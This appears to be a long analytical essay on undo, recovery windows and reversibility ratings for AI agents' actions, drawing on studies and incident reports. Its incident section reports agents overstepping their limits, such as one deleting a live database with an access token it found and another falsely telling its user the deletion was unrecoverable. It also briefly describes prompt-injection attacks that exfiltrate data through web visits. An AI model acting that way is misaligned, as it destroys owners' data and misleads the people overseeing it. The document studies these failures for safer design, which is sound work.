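Gmail's Undo Send appears to make sending an email reversible. Google introduced it as an experiment in 2009 and made it an official part of Gmail's web version in 2015 (Fortune, 2015). After clicking "Send", the user has 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds to click "Undo", depending on a setting that Google's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds* more accurately calls the "Send cancellation period". After that, the sender cannot recall the message, as the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send* warns its staff and students.

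Undo Send delays the irreversible step without making it reversible. Thirty seconds can be enough for a person, because people often notice a slip immediately. The delay is much less useful when an agent sends the email and nobody is watching. If the principal checks the agent's outgoing mail once an hour, at a time unrelated to when any message is sent, a 30-second delay gives only one chance in 120 that the check comes in time. A half-hour delay gives one chance in two, and an hour's delay guarantees a check before the email goes out, although the principal still has to spot the mistake. An hour may be too long for a reply to a waiting customer, so the delay should depend on the message.

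### Undo compared with warnings

The designer Aza Raskin argues in *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo* (A List Apart) that programs should let people undo an action instead of asking "Are you sure?" beforehand. People who have often clicked "OK" learn to close a document and dismiss the warning in a single movement, and realise their mistake only afterwards. A louder warning makes them want to get rid of it faster. Making the response harder doesn't solve the problem either. The game Guild Wars requires players to type a character's name before deleting it, but Raskin thinks this makes them concentrate on the typing instead of the decision. He prefers Gmail's approach, which moves a deleted message to the trash and immediately offers an undo. Someone who misses the offer can still retrieve the message from the trash.

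Raskin gives examples but no measurements, and research on security warnings supports only part of his argument. In 2015 Bonnie Anderson and colleagues scanned people's brains as they saw the same warnings repeatedly. Activity in visual processing areas fell sharply at the second viewing and kept falling after that. Warnings that changed their appearance held people's attention better. But a 2013 field study by Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt, covering over 25 million browser warnings, found that people often obey them. Firefox users clicked through about a tenth of malware and phishing warnings and a third of warnings about insecure connections. Chrome users clicked through 70.2% of insecure-connection warnings, so a warning's effect depends heavily on its design and context.

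Undo also has the advantage of taking up people's time only after a mistake. As a made-up example, someone deletes 1,000 items, ten of them by mistake. Confirming each deletion takes two seconds, or 33 minutes in total, and if they read only one confirmation in ten, this prevents one mistake on average. With undo, they might notice nine of the mistakes in time and spend ten seconds reversing each, or 90 seconds in total.

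Now suppose an agent does the deleting, and the principal notices only one of the ten mistakes in time. Undo still saves time, but it rescues no more items than the warnings that nobody reads. The principal would do better to read a few prompts carefully. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends confirmation when the next step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's usual scope, and otherwise favours drafts, dry runs, recycle bins and staged execution. If prompts are rarer, people should also take longer to get into the habit of approving them without reading.

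Careful reading may not be enough, however. Someone who closes a document usually knows what is in it, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that a person approving an agent's step has to judge it as an expert would while tracking the agent's plan, current state and past actions. The paper argues that current interfaces are not designed to support that load on memory and attention.

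### What undo and open options do to people

Undo can also make people less careful. Dix and colleagues describe a flaw in Word 5.1, where switching to outline view disabled undo for earlier edits. Because undo was otherwise so reliable, users could come to depend on it and take more risks. An undo that works 99% of the time will therefore lead to some permanent errors that nobody would have made without it.

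Word 6 fixed an earlier flaw and let users undo up to 100 steps, but this created a new danger. A user could accidentally undo everything back to a blank page, then hit the space bar while reaching for the redo button. The program treated the space as a new edit and discarded the list of steps to redo, so the work was lost. Dix and colleagues suggest asking for confirmation after a large undo, because the undo itself is then dangerous. They argue from examples and did not measure how often users took such risks. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, some agents similarly acted more often once they had a restore tool.

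Other experiments show that people will give up more to keep options open than those options are worth. In a 2004 study by Jiwoong Shin and Dan Ariely, players earned money by clicking inside rooms on a screen, and switching rooms used up clicks. When doors that a player ignored shrank and would eventually disappear, players used clicks to keep them open and earned less as a result. Neither knowing what the rooms paid nor gaining experience with the game removed the tendency. The last experiment suggested that players disliked losing a door more than they valued the flexibility it gave them.

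An agent that gives every reversible option a fixed bonus could make a similar mistake. For example, it might pay to hold three hotel rooms when nothing it could learn would make its principal prefer the second or third.

Being able to change a decision can also make people less happy with what they chose. In 2002 Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert had photography students choose which of their prints to keep. Students who could change their minds later liked their prints less than those whose choice was final, although students had expected no difference. In another of their studies, most people still wanted to be able to change their minds.

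This is a reason to let some choices of taste, such as which picture to hang in the office, become final. It hardly applies to deleted contracts, because whether the contracts still exist matters more than how much the manager likes the decision. The students also made the choices themselves, so the effect may differ when an agent chooses for someone.

### When the mistake is hundreds of steps back

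A person who deletes the wrong paragraph sees the gap immediately and can press undo once. If an agent makes a mistake at step 40 of 300 and its principal looks only at the end, linear undo would reverse 261 steps to remove one. Selective undo would keep the 260 later steps, but only if none of them depends on the mistake. If each later step has an independent 1% chance of depending on it, the chance that none does is 0.99²⁶⁰, or about 7%. If the principal had looked ten steps after the mistake, that chance would have been about 90%. Checking late therefore lowers *r*, the chance that the undo works, as well as *q*, the chance that somebody notices in time.

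The size of each undo step matters too. Word 5.1 treated a short burst of typing as one action. This usually suited people, although an earlier study had found that they could not always predict what undo would reverse. Shneiderman's rule allows the unit of undo to be a single action or a whole data-entry task. For an agent, a natural unit might be everything it did in response to one request, because the principal remembers the request but may never have seen the individual steps.

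*Task-State Governance* tested how people use undo while supervising an agent. Each of 37 participants used both a chat window and a control panel that showed the current state of each application and offered checkpoints and rollback. The researchers replayed recorded runs so the agent made the same errors in both.

| Measure | Control panel | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| People who used rollback | 11 (17 times) | 2 (4 times) |
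| Felt control over recovery, out of 7 | 5.56 | 4.63 |
| Trust, out of 7 | 5.54 | 4.36 |
| Interventions successful by the end | 51.4% | 51.4% |
| Average confidence in answers about the task | 70.4% | 70.8% |
| Sets of answers that were all correct | 57.1% | 45.0% |

People used rollback when they could see it, and 13 of the 17 uses came in tasks that did not call for it. With the panel, they also felt more in control and trusted the agent more, but their interventions succeeded no more often. This is worrying if the added trust and sense of control make them supervise less. People's confidence exceeded their accuracy with both interfaces. The gap was smaller with the panel, but that comparison is based on only about 20 sets of answers for each interface.

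The equal success rates are hard to interpret. If success with one interface had been unrelated to success with the other, about nine people should have succeeded with both, but nobody did. The tasks that people happened to get may have mattered more than the interface. Because the runs were recordings, the study also could not show whether rollback would have repaired anything in live software. In a separate automated test, the system behind the panel restored the earlier state in four of six trials. Two ordinary agents, which had no restore function, failed in all eight of their trials. Across all the automated tasks, the system took about 2.2 times as long as the simpler ordinary agent.

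*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) argues for involving people earlier. Its agent, PISTA, divides spreadsheet work into steps that the user can inspect and change as it works. In a comparison with a baseline agent, taking part affected the 16 participants' task results and how well they understood the tasks. The paper concludes that meaningful oversight requires active participation in decisions as the agent makes them, rather than better review afterwards. Sixteen people are too few to settle that, and taking part in every decision uses up much of the time a person hoped to save with an agent.

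A designer choosing a recovery window needs to know how long people take to notice mistakes an agent makes in their own work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most research on oversight either tests artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual, so there is little evidence on this.

Fourteen participants in the control-panel study returned to try the panel with a live agent, and two asked for automatic checkpoints wherever a failure was likely. If someone also reviewed the work at each checkpoint, that would limit how much the agent could build on a mistake. If the principal of the 300-step agent checked every 30 steps and spotted the mistake at the next check, at most 29 later steps could depend on it. On the same 1% assumption, the chance that selective undo could remove the mistake cleanly would then be at least about 75%, instead of 7%.

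## How often agents act irreversibly, and why labels miss it

Few of the actions that agents take appear to be irreversible, which is reassuring for a principal who checks an agent's work every thirty steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public interface for developers. It found that 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.

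### What the usage records can show

The researchers could not read the calls for privacy reasons, so Claude classified each one from its context, including the developer's instructions and the preceding conversation. The researchers checked the results against internal data where they could. Claude was nearly always right when it found that nobody was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds.

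Claude classified only 0.8% of calls as irreversible, so small errors could change that estimate a lot. If 1% of the calls it labeled reversible were actually irreversible, the true share would be about 1.8%, more than double the estimate. If it wrongly flagged 0.4% of the reversible calls, about half of the calls it flagged would be false alarms.

The researchers also had no reliable way to link calls into complete tasks. If irreversible calls occurred independently at the same rate everywhere, a task with 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. They probably cluster in certain kinds of work, which would lower the share of affected tasks, but we can't tell from the study by how much. Looking at calls one at a time also misses combinations that can be irreversible together, such as deleting a file and then deleting its backup forty calls later.

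Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. The sample consists of calls rather than tasks, so an agent that makes 500 small edits to a program counts a hundred times as much as one that makes five payments. The data cover only Claude, and the researchers couldn't separate real work from tests, which probably account for several of the riskiest groups of calls.

Supervision also varies more than the averages show. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. In Claude Code, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Letting the agent run and interrupting when needed is sensible for code, which people can test and revert, but an interruption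 can't undo an email the agent has already sent to a customer.

The sample dates from late 2025 and early 2026, and Anthropic appears not to have updated the 0.8% figure. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, running to April 2026, covers how people direct the agent in coding work. According to Anthropic's release notes (2026), Claude gained tools in July for sending email and managing calendars in Microsoft 365. As more people use agents for office work, the share of irreversible calls may rise.

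### Shares of tools and shares of calls

The registry Waghmare and Sufi compiled to go with their five-level scale gives a much higher figure. It covers 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to software.

| Level | Meaning | Share of tools | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | 62.1% | Act freely |
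| R1, restorable | The earlier state can come back exactly, and no outsider has seen the change | 5.8% | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | 3.4% | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 7.3% | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it, as with disclosure | 21.5% | Never act alone |

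Of the 203 tools that change anything, 115 are at R4, or 57%.

The 21.5% and the 0.8% are compatible because a share of tools, like Zhai and colleagues' reversibility ratio, doesn't account for how often an agent calls each one. If an agent with five tools makes 124 calls to read and edit documents and then sends one email, 20% of its tools are irreversible but only 0.8% of its calls are. The registry also rates each tool by its broadest effect unless a rule identifies a narrower use, which tends to raise the share of tools it counts as irreversible.

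Weighting tools by popularity can also raise the share that change something. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorted 177,436 MCP tools by whether they read data, reason about it or change something. Tools that change something made up 36.0% of the tools but 64.8% of downloads. Downloads don't measure how often agents call a tool, though. Stein could match only about a fifth of the servers to download figures, and counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. Many of the changes these tools make would also be reversible.

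Servers that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer provided 14.3% of the tools but 45.4% of downloads. No single reversibility label suits their tools, because the same mouse click can open a menu or confirm a payment.

### Labels that disagree

Developers can attach hints to an MCP tool to indicate whether it only reads data, may destroy something or reaches the outside world. The protocol's specification cautions against relying on these hints unless they come from a trustworthy source. Many tools also lack a useful hint. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) reports a census of 98,291 tools in the official MCP registry. Developers had filled in the hint about destruction for 65.8% of the tools, but that hint has no meaning for a tool that only reads. The hint applied to 12.9% of all the tools, and developers had marked 3.1% as destructive.

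A hand count of a different sample gave a higher figure. For *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), two people went through 40 randomly chosen code repositories and found that 319 of the 1,519 tools (21%) were destructive. The study's automated search had flagged only 54 of the 319. Many of the others were hard to find because developers had registered them through wrappers or generated them from tables.

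Reading a tool's description may not help, since *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) finds that descriptions can differ from what the code does. The paper recommends that developers disclose any behaviour that changes data or sends it elsewhere.

Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their own levels for the 481 tools where they could find comparable ones. The translated levels differed from those in their registry for 118 tools, about one in four. The hints gave the more cautious level for 85 of these and the less cautious level for 33. Some disagreement was inevitable, because no combination of hints translates to R2. More worryingly, an agent following the hints could have used 20 tools without asking when the registry required approval. Developers had marked ten of those 20 as read-only, although the registry rates them irreversible.

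The registry is not a reliable standard either, because its ratings are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi produced with AI assistance. To check them, Sufi reviewed 150 tools and rated 148. His ratings matched the registry for 75, were higher for 67 and lower for six. As a coauthor, he was not an independent reviewer, and for 139 of the tools he approved, in batches, ratings that an AI system had proposed. At least one of the AI's suggestions was wrong, because it rated a browser search tool as having no effect and overlooked an option that writes the results to a file.

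The matches were mostly at the two ends of the scale. Sufi agreed with the registry on 58 of the 68 tools the registry placed at R0 or R4, but on only 17 of the 80 he rated from the levels in between. He agreed with one of its 31 R1 ratings and considered the other 30 tools harder to undo. Because the sample included every R1 and R2 tool, it exaggerates the disagreement across the whole registry. Weighting each level by its size gives a match rate of about 74%, but an agent that relies on undoing its actions depends on the middle ratings.

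Many of the differences came from assumptions about which effects count. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, for example, moving a meeting is rated by whether the calendar entry can be restored, and any emails the move automatically sends to guests are incidental. A reviewer who counts those emails as disclosure will choose a higher level. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which presents another rating scheme, labels creating a calendar event reversible even when it involves outsiders, but labels appending text to a file irreversible. An agent with a saved copy of the file can undo the added text more completely than it can undo a calendar event involving outsiders.

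### When reading discloses something

Waghmare and Sufi tested how their levels would affect approvals by replaying 2,158 recorded runs of agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. They worked out which calls each policy would have paused for approval. In 949 of the runs, an attacker had planted instructions in material the agent read.

| Policy | Attack actions paused, out of 29 | Pauses in 1,209 runs without an attack |
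|---|---|---|
| Pause only high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Pause anything that changes data | 18 | 1,895 |
| Use reversibility levels and track what the agent has read | 29 | 1,904 |
| Do the same, with backups for eligible files | 29 | 1,903 |

All 11 extra attack actions that the reversibility policy paused involved visits to web pages. A visit can disclose private data even though it looks like reading, because the web address can carry the data to whoever runs the site. The policy therefore rates a visit as irreversible if the agent has already read data and the site is not on an approved list. When Waghmare and Sufi treated visits as ordinary reading, the number of attack actions paused fell back to 18. Whether a call discloses anything can depend on what the agent did earlier, which a fixed label on the tool can't capture.

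The levels did not reduce interruptions. The agent would have paused about 1.6 times per ordinary run, about as often as if it had asked before every change, and backups removed only one pause. The replay can't be used to estimate how much harm the policy would prevent, because only 29 of the 47 successful attacks could be tied to a particular action and the recorded agents were never actually paused.

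### Testing whether the undo works

A rating of "restorable" is useful only if the undo works when someone needs it. In addition to the file tests described earlier, Waghmare and Sufi tested Git, which programmers use to record versions of their work as "commits", the database system SQLite, and three web browsers. These are some of the results:

| Action | Attempted undo | Result |
|---|---|---|
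| Make a Git commit | Undo the latest commit | Restores the earlier state |
| Make a commit while combining two versions | Undo the latest commit | Restores the files but loses Git's record that a merge was in progress |
| Make a commit, after which a colleague makes another | Undo the latest commit | Removes the colleague's commit from the history and leaves the agent's |
| Create a database table, after which a colleague adds a row | Delete the table | Erases the colleague's row |
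| Update a database record | Run the rollback command | Changes nothing, because the update is already permanent |
| Close a tab with unsaved plain text | Reopen the closed tab | Text returns in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari |
| Close a tab with unsaved text in a rich-text editor | Reopen the closed tab | Text is lost in all three browsers |

Deleting the table returned the database to the state it was in before the agent acted. A test that compared only those two states would count the undo as a success, even though the deletion destroyed a colleague's work.

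The program prevented this kind of loss by first checking whether anyone had changed the relevant data since the agent's action. If someone had, it undid nothing and left the matter to a person. For the updated database record, saving the old value beforehand also worked better than the rollback command. This method restored the record without disturbing a later change to another one, and did nothing if someone had since changed the same record.

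Each Git, database and browser scenario used only two made-up examples, so the tests show how an undo can fail but not how often. The browsers also ran in different set-ups, which may explain some of the differences between them.

### Sources of hidden irreversibility

An action that looks undoable can have permanent effects in several ways:

- Disclosure. People can't unread a message, and they or other agents may pass it on. In a test of cooperating company agents in *EAIR* (2026), one agent forwarded 70 of 73 disclosures, on matters such as performance ratings, to the person who had made the request.
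- Other people's reliance. Somebody acts on the change before anyone reverses it. If an agent enters the wrong price and a colleague quotes it to a customer, correcting the spreadsheet does not withdraw the quote.
- Later edits. Restoring the whole earlier state erases the work that people have done since, as in the tests with files and databases.
- Triggered automation. The action sets off other programs, and undoing it leaves their changes in place.
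- Expired recovery windows. The undo was available when the agent acted but not when somebody noticed the mistake, perhaps because the backup had been overwritten or the return period had ended. A label without a deadline gives no warning of this.
- Missing compensation. No available tool can make up for the action, and the recovery system may skip it without telling anyone.

Automation is especially easy to miss because the agent may see only a message that its call succeeded. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates a company on the business platform ServiceNow, with more than 4,000 automatic rules and 55 workflows. In one example, assigning a fourth piece of equipment to an employee lowers the employee's security clearance. This triggers another workflow that takes away any equipment requiring a higher clearance. Neither workflow restores the clearance if the agent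 takes back the fourth item. In another example, a single call led to 88 recorded changes across four database tables.

Gupta and colleagues tested four leading models from late 2025 on 50 tasks. The models completed 2% to 8% of the tasks without breaking a rule when they saw only the tools' replies, and 14% to 30% when they also saw a log of every database change. The tasks deliberately included hidden side effects, so these rates don't apply to ordinary office work. The results suggest that a log can help an agent notice what it has changed, although many companies restrict access to such logs or find them expensive to keep.

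A recovery system's assumptions can also create hidden irreversibility. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records an agent's tool calls and steps in when one fails. It retries the call if the fault looks temporary, then looks for an alternative. If neither works, it compensates for each earlier call in reverse order, for instance by cancelling a flight the agent booked. Developers can specify which tool compensates for which, or let a language model work it out.

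If RAC finds no compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues explain that raising an error whenever compensation is missing would interfere with normal use, since a page cannot be "unprinted". But suppose an agent books a flight, emails the itinerary to a client and then fails to book a car. RAC would cancel the flight but do nothing about the email, so the rollback could finish without an error while the client still expected the visit. Perera and colleagues call this treatment a simplification, and suggest letting users decide or asking a language model whether the tool has side effects.

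Waghmare and Sufi make the opposite assumption and treat an unrecognised call as irreversible. That causes more interruptions, but it also alerts someone to calls whose effects are unknown. Knowing how to undo an action doesn't guarantee that the undo will work. Kang and colleagues describe the undo sequences that their POLAR system finds as hypotheses, not proof that recovery will succeed. In one of RAC's tests, the last of three flight bookings always failed and the agent had to cancel the first two. RAC succeeded in two of three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in none of three with GPT-5.4. Six runs are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that recovery can fail even when every booking has a matching cancellation.

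### What an unreliable undo does to the file example

These problems affect different parts of the rule p × q × r × L > c. Disclosure and reliance reduce *L*, the loss that undoing avoids, because some harm remains after the files are restored. An expired window reduces *q*, the chance that somebody notices in time. Later edits, automation and missing compensation mostly reduce *r*, the chance that the undo works.

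For the old office files, quarantine is better than immediate deletion only if *q* × *r* exceeds 0.2. Suppose only half of the attempts to restore the files succeed, perhaps because an automatic cleanup sometimes empties the quarantine folder. Then *r* is 0.5, and *q* has to exceed 0.4. If *q* is 0.6, quarantine is still better, but its advantage falls from 2 to 0.5. If *r* is below 0.2, quarantine is worse than immediate deletion even when somebody notices every mistake in time.

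An agent that doesn't know its undo is unreliable may also go ahead when it should do nothing. Suppose the chance that somebody needs the files is 10%, so deleting them outright is worth −1 and leaving them alone is worth 0. If *q* is 0.3 and the agent assumes that restoration always works, it will value quarantine at

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × (1 − 0.3) × 100 − 1 = 1.

It will therefore quarantine the files and later delete whatever nobody has asked for. If restoration really works only half the time, the true value is

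0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.5) × 100 − 1 = −0.5.

The agent should have left the files alone.

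## Incidents in which undo failed or came from outside the agent

In at least five publicised cases between July 2025 and November 2026, AI agents deleted data that people needed. The owners recovered the data in four cases, although three of those owners did not know at first that they could. In a sixth case, a chatbot misled a customer without deleting anything, so a backup would not have helped.

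### Five deletions

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a company for entrepreneurs, was using Replit, a service whose agent writes software from plain-language requests. He reported that the agent had deleted a database without permission and told him that nobody could restore it. A Replit spokesperson said in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* that the agent had "hallucinated" that claim. Replit reversed the deletion using checkpoints, which are saved earlier versions. It also changed the agent to search Replit's documentation so that it gives users more accurate information.

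In February 2026 a venture capitalist named Davidov let Claude Cowork, an Anthropic tool that edits files on a user's computer, work in his file system. By his account in NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*, the tool deleted 15 years of family files, which were also gone from iCloud Drive, Apple's online storage. When he called Apple, he learned that iCloud keeps removed files for 30 days, and he began retrieving tens of thousands of them.

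PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental firms. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the company's data loss to 24 April 2026. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a test version of the system. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent met a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting provider. It used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Railway recovered the data within three days.

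In September 2026 a developer asked Claude Code to refresh a second copy of a software project. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the existing script couldn't do this, so the agent wrote another to delete the old copy. The copy contained 614 directory junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The new script followed them into the live project. In 103 seconds it deleted 55,550 files, 48,218 of which, by the developer's reckoning, belonged to the live project. It also damaged the local Git history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the history as unrecoverable.

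In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages of some old lecture notes. Tom's Hardware reported in *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire* that Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law. Renumbering pages shouldn't have put other files at risk. Baude recovered everything from the version history in Dropbox, an online storage service. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, adds that nobody has disclosed which model he used or how it got access to his files.

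| Case | Copies lost or hidden | Source of the recovery | Time the deletion took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | None reported | Replit's checkpoints | Not reported |
| Davidov's family files | Files in iCloud Drive | iCloud's 30-day store | Not reported |
| PocketOS | Backups tied to the volume | The hosting provider | 9 seconds |
| Stock-options project | Local Git history | No recovery reported | 103 seconds |
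| Baude's notes | None reported | Dropbox's version history | At most a lunch break |

### What happened at PocketOS

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been restricted. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He says Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted, so each one had full power over the account. Railway's statement, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment were available. It concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the job required.

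Both agree that a token meant for a narrow job could delete a live database. The only tokens Abdelwahab mentions that are limited to one kind of operation, such as changing domains, are for outside apps that a user connects to Railway. A token restricted to the live environment might therefore still have deleted the live volume, though one restricted to staging would presumably have failed.

Crane's and Abdelwahab's accounts of the recovery differ mainly because Crane wrote first, about 30 hours after the deletion. Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. Railway could not yet tell him whether it could recover anything more recent. Abdelwahab later wrote that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, that Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters, and that PocketOS had all its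 data back. He did not say which copy Railway used. Crane confirmed the recovery on 27 April in a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

Railway's dashboard held deleted volumes for 48 hours, so a deletion made there would have been easy to undo. The agent used Railway's API, which deleted volumes immediately. A single reversibility label for "delete volume" would therefore have been wrong for one of the two routes. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to the API and also delayed the deletion of backups.

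### Backups within the agent's reach

In the rule p × q × r × L > c, *r* has to be the chance that the undo works after this particular mistake. A backup's everyday reliability can be a poor guide to that. A copy tied to a volume may be good for repairing a bad edit to the database, but it is no use if the agent deletes the volume and the copy with it. Similarly, the local Git history in the stock-options project could have reversed a bad change to the code, but it was in the folder that the script was emptying.

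Suppose an intact backup restores the office's old files 95% of the time, but 40% of the agent's mistakes also destroy the backup. Then *r* is 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. Keeping the backup is worthwhile only if the chance *q* that somebody notices in time exceeds 0.35. If the backup always survived, that threshold would be 0.21.

An agent can use any access it finds, as well as the access its principal meant to give it. Nobody gave the PocketOS agent a token for deleting volumes. Crane says that the project's rules and Cursor's own both warned against destructive actions, but these instructions didn't protect the database.

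Keeping a second copy online may not be enough, because synchronisation software makes two folders match and can repeat a deletion in the second. Davidov's files had also vanished from iCloud Drive, and he recovered them only because Apple keeps deleted files for a while.

If an agent cannot touch a backup at all, a person has to do every restoration. A system can avoid this by letting the agent make backups and restore from them, but not delete or overwrite them.

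### False beliefs about what can be restored

The PocketOS agent underestimated the damage it could do, while Replit's agent wrongly ruled out a recovery that was available. The second kind of error is also harmful, because users who are told that recovery is impossible may not try it, or may start rebuilding over the data that is left. If a restoration would work 90% of the time but half of users never attempt it for this reason, the effective value of *r* is only 0.45.

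People made this mistake too. Davidov didn't know about the 30-day store until he called Apple. Crane didn't know that Railway could recover the database, so he restored the three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the missing bookings by hand. An agent that has just deleted something should therefore look up the recovery options instead of answering from memory, and tell the user about any deadline for using them.

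In several cases the agent probably did not consider reversibility, because it took what it was deleting to be disposable. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that an agent mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it while trying to undo an error. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), described a similar fault in GPT-5.6, in which the model tried to point the setting that identifies the user's home directory to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home directory by mistake. This happened most often when users had given the coding agent full access and left its protections off.

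A standing instruction to quarantine files before deleting them would work even when an agent mistakes valuable files for scraps, whereas a rule to be careful with valuable files would not. If the agent in the stock-options project had renamed the old copy and built a new one beside it, the links inside would have done no harm. The agent could have delayed the deletion until somebody had checked both copies.

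In IT Brew's article, Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends that agents leave critical tasks to fixed scripts, which can use specified credentials and save an "undo file" describing the original state. A script the agent has just written is harder to trust, because nobody has tested it on folders that contain links.

The agents' own explanations are weak evidence about why they acted. Crane questioned the PocketOS agent after the incident and presents its answer as a confession that it broke its safety rules. But a language model can produce a plausible account of a mistake without having reasoned that way at the time. Such text can be wrong even about simple facts, as the false statement by Replit's agent shows.

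### Damage that outruns notice

The script in the stock-options project deleted about 540 files a second, and the agent warned the developer only after the script had finished. Only someone already watching could have read an alert and stopped it. The call to Railway took nine seconds, which left even less time to intervene.

Slower deletions did not always give people a useful chance to intervene. Saw_Moe, a user of Google's Antigravity coding tool, posted a message in which the agent said a delete command had been running for more than 16 minutes and had removed the project's source code. In a case described by the security website The CyberSec Guru, a deletion script ran in the background for four minutes before the agent noticed and tried to stop it. The user later ran recovery software, which found the file names but only zeros in place of the contents, because the solid-state drive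 had already erased them. Deleted contents often remain on an older magnetic disk until something overwrites them, so the same command can be easier to undo on one machine than another.

Since people rarely stop a deletion halfway, the recovery window afterwards matters more. Baude needed a window longer than a lunch break. Crane had told Railway's chief executive about the loss within ten minutes, so 48 hours would have been ample, but it might not be enough for every office. PocketOS lost its database on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour window would have closed on Sunday afternoon. If its customers had worked only on weekdays, a less obvious loss might have gone unnoticed until Monday.

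### Harm that no backup could undo

In the sixth case, Air Canada's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt wrong advice about bereavement fares. Restoring every record on the airline's website would not have changed what he had read or paid. He needed a legal claim to get part of his money back, whereas Baude only had to open his version history.

Deleting data can also have effects of this kind. On the Saturday after PocketOS lost its database, rental firms had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Railway's recovery brought back the missing records but could not undo that day's disruption. As with a late payroll, the day's losses do not count towards *L*.

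Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, which sells a "rewind" function for changes that agents make, told IT Brew that bank transfers and actions outside an organisation's control are harder to undo.

### What incident reports leave out

One well-documented case shows that a safeguard can fail, but not how often, because nobody knows how many similar tasks went well. Sottiaux said that OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" of deleted files. If that meant ten reports, the rate would be one in a million over ten million sessions but one in ten thousand over 100,000, and some users who lost files may not have reported it. Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of tool calls appear irreversible is a share of a known total, but it doesn't measure how many of those calls were mistakes.

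Uneventful recoveries also go unreported, because somebody who retrieves a folder from the recycle bin has little reason to tell a journalist. Suppose agents delete the wrong files 10,000 times and the owners recover them in 9,000 cases. If 1% of the recoveries and 20% of the permanent losses become public, there will be 90 stories about recoveries and 200 about permanent losses. Recoveries would then make up 31% of the stories, although owners recovered their files 90% of the time. The four recoveries among the five deletions above are no more reliable as an estimate of the recovery rate, because those cases became known for being dramatic.

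The most serious omission may be deletions that nobody noticed in time. Leaving them out biases incident reports in the other direction, making *q* look higher than it is. Somebody noticed every deletion described here, usually because a great deal vanished at once. If an agent removes last year's tax records and nobody looks for them until the backup has expired, no report will appear before then, and the owner may not connect the loss with the agent.

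Several articles may also rest on one person's account. Coverage of the 48,218 files is based on a single Reddit post, which its author or the site has since removed, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. The PocketOS case is better supported, because the hosting provider confirmed the deletion, the token's wide access and the recovery. However, the account of what the agent was doing beforehand comes mostly from Crane.

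People can also blame the wrong program. One developer publicly accused Claude Code of repeatedly destroying uncommitted changes to a project, then found that one of their own tools had caused the losses by repeatedly resetting the folder.

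## What undo and approval cost in running systems

An office pays for its backups every month, even in the many months when an agent deletes nothing important. In the rule p × q × r × L > c, that payment is *c*, which the file example assumed to be 1. Measurements of running systems suggest that machine time is usually a small part of *c*, and that the time people spend approving an agent's actions can be a large part.

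### Full copies and copy-on-write

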